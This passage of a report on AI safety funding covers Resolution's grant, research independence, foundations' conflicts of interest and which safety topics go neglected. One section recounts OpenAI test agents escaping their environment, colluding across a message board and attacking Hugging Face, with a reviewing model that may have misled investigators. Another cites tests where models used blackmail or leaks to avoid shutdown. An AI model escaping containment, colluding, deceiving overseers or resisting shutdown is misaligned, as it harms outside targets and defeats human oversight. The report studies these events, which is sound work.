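Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also came from AISI's alignment team, which had run The Alignment Project. More of the team were due to follow. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics to study how AI systems learn. Resolution wants to develop theory that would give people good reason to trust a system before they train it, and to have AI models do much of the research.

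*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Coefficient as Resolution's only funder so far. The grant is more than four times The Alignment Project's pool, but $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The guaranteed $108 million is still about three times the pool, and it goes to one organisation, while the pool funds 60 projects.

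AISI could hardly have matched this. Before it had the grant, Resolution hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, more than AISI's whole annual budget. Resolution also pays well above normal nonprofit and university salaries, though less than frontier developers once company shares are included. It said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* that it had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months. It aims for 40 to 80 within two years, compared with AISI's technical staff of just over 100.

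The founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers was already limiting how fast funders could spend money on alignment, and that Resolution might worsen it by trying to hire the same people. They also worried about early-career researchers, because Resolution did not plan to hire anyone who still needed a lot of mentoring.

Irving and his colleagues may well produce more alignment research with $160 million than they could have inside a government department, and they intend to publish most of it, so AISI could use the results. But AISI also needs people who can judge research proposals, advise ministers and work out whether a developer's claims are true, and published papers do not replace them. If a second round of The Alignment Project would have depended on the people who left, private money stopped it without anyone cutting a budget. The departures and the cancelled round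 came within months of each other, but AISI did not connect them in its notice.

People also move in the other direction. AISI has hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Irving himself had come from the private sector. The United States has had one prominent departure. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the American institute under President Biden, later joined Anthropic, but she had been one of Biden's technology advisers and might have left after the change of government anyway. Two well-known departures are too few to show whether public institutes lose more people than they gain, which would be easy to check with staff records that included salaries and where people went next.

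### Philanthropy as a bridge

Private funders might be paying first only because governments take so long. On this view, philanthropy fills in until public money arrives, and the present shortage of public money may not be permanent. If advanced AI could become dangerous within a few years, waiting for dozens of countries to agree on a fund would be a bad plan.

Harris and Deb made this case for international governance. They wanted foundations to set up an "Interim International AI Institution" straight away to help governments avoid writing incompatible rules, bring together technical and legal experts, and publish what it learned. The same reasoning applies to research funding, though the institution was not a research fund. Foundations have what the paper calls "risk capital", money they can spend quickly on something that may fail. Once the institution had proved effective, its backers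 might hand it over to the United Nations. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he was recommending a bigger role for his own field.

The argument about speed has some support. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from its launch to its first awards. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Coefficient was assessing one organisation and AISI had more than 800 applications to read. Harris and Deb also mention the UN's advisory body on AI, which philanthropists helped pay for so that it could start work before member states had contributed.

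Their main historical example is Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, who promised $1 billion to the UN in 1997. The United States was then withholding more than $1 billion in membership dues, and Turner originally meant to cover the debt. He instead used the gift to create the UN Foundation, which pays for particular UN causes and has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors, including governments. In this case, private money seems to have attracted some public money.

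If a donor pays a government's overdue bill, as Turner first proposed, the government has less reason to pay it and may expect someone to cover the next one too. Harris and Deb accept that the UN should never have needed the money. A foundation funding AI safety could reduce this risk by paying for a fixed period or by making its later payments conditional on a public contribution.

Another of their examples fits the idea of a bridge less well. The Gates Foundation, which had been giving to the World Health Organization (WHO) since 1998, gave it $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the United States' $893 million. This money has plainly increased what the WHO can do, but after two decades it looks like a permanent part of the budget. The UN Foundation is also still operating, and neither donor has handed its role over to governments.

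Harris and Deb wrote in 2024 that no intergovernmental body had a role in AI governance. The UN has since set up its scientific panel, so governments filled part of the gap without taking over an institution that foundations had built. There is less sign of a handover to governments in research funding. Resolution plans to seek a mix of funders once it has shown some success, but it has not said it expects any to be governments.

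## Is privately funded safety research independent?

Privately funded safety research is usually independent in some respects and dependent in others. For example, a research group that takes no money from developers may still need their permission to study an unreleased model. In medicine, company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI safety research, so most of the evidence comes from the terms of individual projects.

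### Four parts of independence

Independence from a funder or developer has four parts:

- *Choice of question*: the researchers decide what to study.
- *Access*: they can get the models and data they need, and the developer cannot limit them to whatever suits it.
- *Freedom to publish*: they can report everything they find, including the embarrassing parts.
- *No stake in the result*: they gain or lose nothing whatever the answer is.

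A project can be independent in some ways but not others. A professor with a company grant might pick her own topic, study a model that anyone can download, and publish without the company's approval, but she would still like the company to renew the grant. A government inspector has no financial stake in the result but may see only the files that the company hands over. A developer's own staff have the best access, but their employer decides what they work on, can stop them from publishing, and may pay them partly in shares.

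### Influence without instructions

A funder can change what a field finds without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose 20 honest teams apply for grants to study whether a safeguard works. Ten use a test that the safeguard nearly always passes, and ten use a harder one that it nearly always fails. The funder finds the easier test more sensible, so it funds eight teams that use it and two that use the harder one. Readers then see about eight reassuring papers and two worrying ones, when an even split would have produced about five of each.

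Developers can have a similar effect by limiting access to their models. An evaluator who gets two days with a model will probably find fewer faults than one who gets two months, and can truthfully report finding few. A group that hopes to renew its only grant when it runs out in a year also has a reason not to annoy the funder, and its staff may act on that reason without discussing it.

Careers can also affect independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, and that those who used to work for AI companies may hold shares they can't yet sell. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. People also move between funders. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen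 from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease, according to Smith's interview. Such moves aren't improper, but in a small field a researcher who criticises an organisation may be criticising a future employer.

### Evidence from drug trials

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

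| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | low |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | very low |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | – |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful, because its interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results to almost three times as many.

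Sponsored studies did no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. They did better on blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed the problem. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can affect a study, including how it frames the question, which results it reports and how it words the conclusions. For example, a well-run trial could still favor a new drug by comparing it with too small a dose of the old one.

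Some of the gap might arise because companies pay for large trials mainly when early results look good, and those trials would succeed more often under any sponsor. The reviewers nonetheless concluded that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results. The lower agreement between results and conclusions supports this, because a drug's early promise would not explain why a paper's conclusions overstate its own data.

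### Evidence from AI research

Research on AI funding has mostly measured how common company ties are. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared the influence of large technology companies on academic research with that of the tobacco industry. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point received money from these companies or worked for them. This broad measure counts a small award from ten years ago the same as a laboratory that runs on company money, and it doesn't show whether the people with ties reached different conclusions.

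*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that company-funded papers are becoming more numerous and more influential, and that they increasingly cite one another and cite fewer papers without such funding. This could mean that company-funded researchers are overlooking work done without company money. It could also reflect the cost of research, since the teams with enough computing power to build on each other's experiments often have company funding. The study covers AI research in general, so it can't settle whether company-funded *safety* research is too favorable to the companies.

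Disclosure is easier to check. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* examined an article by Bommasani and colleagues on how evidence should guide AI policy, and reported that five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The critics disagreed with the article and so had a reason to look for faults, but a reader deciding how much to trust policy advice would want to know about such affiliations.

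The risk ratios from medicine do not carry over to AI safety. A drug company wants its drug to work, but it is much less clear what a developer wants from a study of its model's bad behaviour. Such a study might scare off customers, but it might also make the company look careful or its technology look powerful. The medical comparison also depends on having plenty of studies by people without company money, and few outsiders can study an unreleased model. Foundations have no product to sell, but one that exists because its donors think AI is dangerous may prefer findings that agree with them, which would bias research towards finding danger. Cochrane's review can't be used to measure this bias, because its baseline was studies with other sponsors.

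Researchers could run a version of the medical comparison on released models by pairing company-funded studies with studies of the same question and model that had no company funding. Reviewers who didn't know who had funded each study would then rate how favourable its result was. Until someone does this, the medical evidence gives good reason to expect company money to have some effect, but we can't use it to estimate how large that effect is.

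### The AI Safety Fund

AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023, and an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes plans that gave researchers a fair amount of independence. The fund would support independent researchers and make their results public. The first grants went to people the fund had invited, and later rounds would be open calls.

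The fund would pay only for research on versions of models that developers had already deployed. Grantees therefore could not use the money to study a model before release, when a bad result might still have delayed it, or a model that a company used only internally.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, began managing the fund directly. The closure removed the organisation that had separated the companies from the grants, though they hadn't pushed Meridian out. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published that December, lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund had asked for those proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still managed it. The announcement mentions "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or say whether they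 chose the grants before or after the Forum took over.

One of the grantees, Apollo Research, also tests Anthropic's models, so it received money from a fund partly financed by a company it evaluates. The grant was for tools that detect deceptive behaviour in AI agents, not for evaluating Anthropic. Apollo also concluded that its own tests of Claude 4.6 were not reliable evidence of alignment, which does not appear to favour the company.

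The fund now appears to be winding down and may never make another grant, so its grantees have little reason to please it. But they have to find a new funder, which may put its own pressures on them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, and Redwood Research works on controlling them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the nonprofits published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

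*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist carried it out.

| Part of independence | What the investigators had | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Seven agreed questions, six of them close to ones they had proposed in an earlier post | OpenAI requested the seventh and set the dates; its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope |
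| Access | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers | They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Freedom to publish | They could describe their scope and terms, and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important | OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
| Stake in the result | No payment from OpenAI | About $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models, and a need for good relations with developers |

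Coefficient Giving partly funds Redwood, having helped it get started and given it $36 million in November 2025. One version of the report, quoted by a legal news site, describes Redwood's Greenblatt as contracting with METR for the investigation. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for this kind of assessment, though it accepts free credits.

The investigators could not have done the work without those credits, although the credits were not a fee. They depended on OpenAI for analysis as well as access. Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately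 misled them.

The investigators' access improved during their work. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises and at first supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected. After the investigators listed the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much more complete set, which they checked against a random sample of messages. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

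Under the publication terms, the report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything that mattered to the conclusions without letting the investigators describe the gap. The statement could have warned readers about such a removal without revealing the material. In the published version, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing in this way.

Wijk and colleagues still faced a less formal pressure. They admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their main findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart were in contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. But the report's scope excluded some of the questions where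 a bad answer could have hurt OpenAI most, such as whether its safeguards were adequate and whether its fixes would work.

METR wants more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

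### Foundations' financial ties

Philanthropic money kept OpenAI from paying its own investigators. This helps less if the philanthropist also has a stake in a developer.

The OpenAI Foundation has by far the most obvious conflict of interest. If bad news about safety cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation's 26% holding would lose about $2.2 billion, nearly nine times its estimated spending on AI resilience this year. Manifund notes that an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the resilience team. The Foundation may still fund excellent research on problems that all developers share, but it would be a poor choice as the only funder of an investigation into OpenAI.

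Several other large safety funders have had ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first big funding round, announced in May 2021, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Some may have sold or given away their shares since. Much of the philanthropy in this field has therefore come from people who once invested in the same developer, though this doesn't show that any grant was biased.

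Coefficient Giving's connections are also personal. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator that Coefficient grew out of, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* also appears to list him as a member of Coefficient's board, though Coefficient's own records would be a better source. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, who may soon have a lot of money to give away. Berger told him that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between the two companies.

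Coefficient makes grants and also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. To limit the conflict of interest this can create, it announced in October 2026 that by default it will give any shares it receives from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the rule is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". Manifund reports that the investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

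The rule removes the direct stake but might leave an indirect one. Coefficient has supported the malaria charity for 15 years. Suppose it plans to give the charity $100 million, and the donated shares then bring in $40 million. If Coefficient cuts its own grant to $60 million, it has $40 million more for other things, so it gains from a rise in AI share prices much as if it had kept the shares. This is another case of crowding out. Coefficient could avoid it by leaving its grants unchanged. It has no need to cut them, since the charity says it has room for $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years. The rule also doesn't cover any shares that Coefficient's donors own themselves.

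The Astralis Foundation has a stricter policy. Manifund reports that Astralis takes no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees, and that no single donor dominates its funding. This protects Astralis from some of the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it also means turning away many of the people most likely to give to AI safety in the next few years.

### Does scrutiny depend on AI share prices?

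In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If share prices fall, there may be less money for scrutiny. Funders may also not want to pay for scrutiny that lowers share prices.

The first worry applies more to future funding than to current funding. Smith reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away so far. That fortune may still depend to some extent on the success of AI, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops it. But the grant that supported Redwood did not depend on Anthropic or OpenAI going public.

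New money will be more exposed to Anthropic's share price. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

How much a fall in AI share prices would reduce funding depends on what donors do with their shares. Take two foundations that each give away 10% of their assets a year, one with 90% of its money in AI shares and the other with 20%. If AI shares lose half their value, the first has to cut a $100 million budget to $55 million, and the second only to $90 million. A serious accident might cause such a fall and also create the most work for investigators, so funding could shrink when it is most needed. Donors can reduce this risk by selling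 early and spreading their investments, or by paying several years of a grant in advance.

The second worry is about incentives, and it applies much more to large shareholders than to researchers. Someone at Redwood on a fixed salary loses nothing when a developer's share price drops. A foundation with $50 billion in one company's shares could lose $500 million if an investigation it paid for took 1% off the price. Its managers might never block such an investigation, but they could easily see other projects as more urgent. A stake can also encourage scrutiny of competitors, since a donor with shares in Anthropic might be quite happy to fund investigations of OpenAI. Funders should therefore disclose their holdings in a developer's competitors as well as in the developer itself.

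Money that stays inside a company raises the question of independence more directly. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the offering price, those shares would be worth $75 billion. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* describes the fund as an entity within the company, with the fund's governance still undecided. Anthropic has said the fund might address AI's effects on workers, for example, but has not said whether it will pay for safety research. If it does, researchers will need to know who can veto a grant.

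### Firewalls, many funders and a common pot

Funders can separate themselves from funding decisions. Meridian provided this separation for the AI Safety Fund, and OpenAI joined The Alignment Project only after AISI had shortlisted the proposals. Such firewalls protect the choice of projects, but they don't give researchers access to a model that its developer wants to keep closed. They also need to last, and the AI Safety Fund's firewall depended on one outside organisation, with apparently no other ready to replace it.

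Researchers can also rely on many funders instead of one. FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety lab, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) argues that a diverse funding base helps the lab stay independent, and names five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund.

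The supporters overlap, however. Schmidt Sciences also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, and so did Tallinn, who was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only donor in 2025. FAR.AI did not publish how much each supporter gave. If the five gave equal amounts, losing one would cost FAR.AI a fifth of its income, which it could probably survive. If one gave 80%, the other four would offer little protection. Even so, several funders with overlapping donors are better than one, because a project that one group of grantmakers dislikes can still appeal to another.

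Koivula and Tlaie propose a more ambitious arrangement, an AI Assessment Fund that would pay for independent tests of companies' models. Each leading AI company would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%. At 2025 spending levels, 0.05% would be between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their auditors. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

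Under this design, an assessor who upset a company would not lose fees from it, because companies would not pay assessors directly. Assessors would also have to move on from a company after a set period, so that they didn't become too attached to it. There would be a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliated.

A company could still leave a voluntary fund if it disliked the assessors' work. If five companies each paid $30 million and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its $150 million, and the other four might reconsider paying. Making the contribution a legal requirement would solve this. The proposal also needs companies to give assessors enough access, which no cost-sharing arrangement can guarantee. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund, and cited Meridian's role as a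 precedent. They made the proposal in July 2025, a month after Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum has since been spending down the AI Safety Fund rather than expanding it.

### Governments have interests too

Public money would not make research neutral. Britain wants to be a centre for AI evaluation, and DARPA wants its research to support American dominance. Governments also have political disputes with parts of the field. Khaleej Times reports that a White House memo accused effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many safety funders have links, of preferring to save "shrimp over families". A researcher known for ties to the movement might reasonably doubt her chances of getting an American government grant. Berger also told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropy can train experts for regulators to hire later.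 He has an interest in this argument because he runs a philanthropy, but AISI's loss of its chief scientist to a Coefficient-funded nonprofit supports his point about staffing. It also suggests that philanthropy may contribute to the problem.

Having both public and private funders is safer than relying on only one, as long as they don't all fund the same projects. If a foundation's donors own shares in an AI developer, a government might still fund research on that developer. A foundation might fund research that embarrasses a minister.

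Private funders can offer developers money for access. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies, according to Manifund. But $20 million is a small sum to a company worth hundreds of billions, and a developer with something to hide can ignore the prize.

A government can pass a law requiring AI developers to give outside investigators access. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the Hugging Face report as posted on the forum LessWrong, praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested legislation if companies would not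 agree. An airline can't choose what the Board looks into or edit its report before publication. Developers would have much less control over the findings of investigators with such powers, whether they were paid by a government, a foundation or a levy on the industry.

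## What gets studied when private funders choose?

Most of the safety papers frontier developers have published are about training models with human feedback or explaining what goes on inside them. Foundations fund a wider mix, including new organisations and efforts to restrict AI, but the largest, Coefficient Giving, concentrates on catastrophic risks. Several topics get little support from either group. It is harder to establish whether they deserve more, because the people who count papers and grants often disagree with the funders about what AI safety should cover.

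### What developers publish

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to identify the safety research that AI companies would do anyway, so that other funders could avoid duplicating it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the category that fits it best.

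| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Human feedback (training models on people's judgements) | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous capabilities) | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (building kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
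| Model organisms (building simple models with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Control (preventing harm even from a model inclined to cause it) | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. Human feedback makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult anyone. Model organisms are much less useful to a company. A demonstration of a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage new rules, and a court might treat it as proof that the company knew of a danger. It may be unclear whose system was at fault in a multi-agent accident, so each developer has less reason to prevent one. Safety by design could take many years and might produce less capable systems. Delaney and colleagues expected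 the last three topics to stay neglected.

Delaney and colleagues were at least partly wrong about model organisms and related experiments. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic published stress tests in which 16 models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid a shutdown. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic's researchers pioneered the topic and might continue despite the incentives. They deliberately left the values of a company's staff and leaders out of their analysis, but those values evidently matter too. Their forecast about multi-agent research has held up better. Google DeepMind helped start a $10 million fund for that research this year, but its partners justified the fund by citing problems that the market would not solve.

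### Research on AI in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) with papers from six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Of these papers, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. These subjects made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities'.

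Strauss and colleagues mainly complain that companies study models in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use them. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight risky areas. The table gives the number of papers in six of these and, in brackets, their share of all the group's generative AI papers. An institution with half of a paper's authors gets credit for half the paper.

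| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Made-up facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |

Some rows fit a commercial explanation. Companies devote twice as large a share of their research as universities do to factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and about a third as large a share to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. But universities study persuasion and addiction just as rarely as companies do, and all eight areas together make up only 4% of company research and 6% of university research. Company funding alone therefore cannot explain much of the gap.

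Access to data may explain more of what gets studied. A developer can see millions of conversations with its chatbot, while a professor has only published incidents and a few old collections of chat logs. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to records of how deployed systems behave, with legal protection for companies that share them.

The study's search can also miss relevant work. It would not count a paper about chatbots that flatter their users unless the title or abstract contained one of the chosen words. The study also excluded system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, so a developer could test every model for persuasion without adding a paper to the count.

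*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues more broadly that AI safety has drawn attention away from racism and other harms that AI already causes. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share of papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

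Much of that difference comes from the definitions. Each paper could belong to only one class, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. A study of a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to black patients would normally be classed as ethics, so it could not raise safety's 11%. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. That result is more informative because it does not follow from the definitions, and it fits Strauss and colleagues' finding that few researchers study AI in use. Silva did not separate the papers by funder, so the result may have little to do with private money.

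### What counting papers misses

Companies don't publish everything they learn, and what they hold back varies by topic. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish, whereas some robustness work would show attackers how to get around a safeguard. A company that spent equally on both could therefore appear to focus mostly on interpretability. Publishing habits also change. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Its safety research could have grown while its paper count fell.

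Counting papers also gives a minor experiment the same weight as a famous method. Citation counts partly correct for this, but a few papers dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data omitted the 2022 paper in which OpenAI described training a model with human feedback. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and including it would have raised OpenAI's total from 17,709 to more than 30,000.

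The rules for giving credit can also change the ranking. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits Google DeepMind with 42 papers if it counts only those the company led, slightly behind MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Counting every paper with at least one author from the company gives DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The first count is a better guide to who chose the question, and the second to how many projects company researchers helped with.

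*How much of AI labs' research is safety?* uses an even cruder count. It classifies 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles alone. A language model estimates how likely each one is to be about safety, and the method then rounds that estimate to yes or no, so a title with a 51% chance counts the same as one with a 99% chance.

### What foundations ask for

Foundations' grants and calls for proposals are the best guide to what they choose to fund. Coefficient Giving finds most of its AI safety grants through its own research, so its open calls cover only part of what it wants to fund. Manifund lists two of these calls for training, events and similar work, and a third, Project Tailwind, for people who want to start AI safety organisations. Tailwind opened in September 2026 and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient automatically filters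 out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a founder who wanted to study everyday errors in medical chatbots would need another funder.

Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include restricting AI through speed limits, liability laws, data-centre certification, veto committees and off-switches. Developers have no obvious commercial reason to pay for most of this, and governments seeking an edge in AI may not want to either. Tallinn is also interested in more constructive work, such as safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

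However, a funder's stated priorities can be a poor guide to where its money goes, and so to which topics are short of money. The fund divided its main 2026 round into three tracks and expected the Freedom track to recommend $2 million to $4 million. That track recommended $31.2 million, about half of the round's total and more than twice the Main track's $13.5 million.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call run with Macroscopic, has a narrower purpose. It supports work on how powers other than the United States and China, such as Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union, could help make AI safe. The two funders expect to give around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The call, which closed on 23 October 2026, was open to writers and people who organise meetings as well as researchers.

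The funders think AI that can automate AI research will probably exist within a decade. They argue that the first such systems will almost certainly be American or Chinese, but that other countries supply parts of the chip industry and could test AI systems independently or check that the great powers were keeping an agreement. Developers have little commercial reason to fund checks on such an agreement. Much of the rest is policy work, however, so not all of the $10 million should count as money for research on verification.

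These foundations support some of the topics that developers' papers neglect. Macroscopic's listed interests, for instance, include cooperation between advanced AI systems, which overlaps with multi-agent safety. A researcher needs only one interested funder, but Coefficient is so much larger than the others that a topic it ignores will probably stay small.

### The missing money for interpretability

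A history of AI safety compiled in 2026 from 323 documented events compared each topic's money with its papers. It seemed to show that interpretability was starved of funding. The money came from 79 recorded grants and government programmes worth $764 million, which the compiler assigned to topics where possible. The compiler then counted preprints whose titles or abstracts contained phrases associated with each topic, and calculated:

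gap = papers on the topic ÷ (the field's average papers per dollar × dollars for the topic)

Interpretability scored about 37, meaning it had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its recorded grants of only $1.04 million at the field's average number of papers per dollar. For example, if the field averaged 10 papers per $1 million, a topic with $1 million in grants and 370 papers would score 37.

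The grant records leave out developers' in-house spending, and a fairly small amount of it would close the gap. Interpretability would need about $38 million if the field's average stayed the same. Developers may well have spent that much, which is roughly the cost of eight researchers for five years at $1 million a year each.

In-house money cannot have paid for most of the papers, though. Delaney and colleagues found just 19 interpretability papers from the three developers over 31 months, while the history's yearly counts imply about 350 interpretability preprints in the same period. The two counts use different definitions, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly twentyfold difference. University salaries, student stipends and general science grants probably paid for much of the rest. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* supports this, since only about 600 of its roughly 2,300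 safety papers had a verified connection to a safety organisation or funder that it tracks.

The records also omit a lot of safety money. Manifund counts 189 grants in 2025 from Coefficient's main AI fund alone, far more than the 79 entries in the whole history. The calculation also excludes investment, and one company, Goodfire, raised $50 million for interpretability, more than enough to close the gap. But the history includes the entire start-up budgets of several government institutes as money for evaluations, which lowers the field's average number of papers per dollar and makes interpretability look further ahead.

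Interpretability papers can also be cheap to produce. Delaney and colleagues note that improving the techniques doesn't require the largest models, so a student can do useful work on a small one that anyone can download. One would expect such a topic to produce many papers per dollar even if it had all the money it needed. The score of 37 is better evidence of incomplete records than of a shortage of money.

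### Neglect or a difference of opinion?

A topic can have few papers because it is unpromising or because something other than money is holding it back. The case that it is neglected is stronger when funders have a reason to avoid it and people with different priorities still agree that it matters. Multi-agent safety meets both conditions. Developers may escape blame for accidents between systems, yet a think tank, a developer, several philanthropic funders and a British government agency have all said it needs work.

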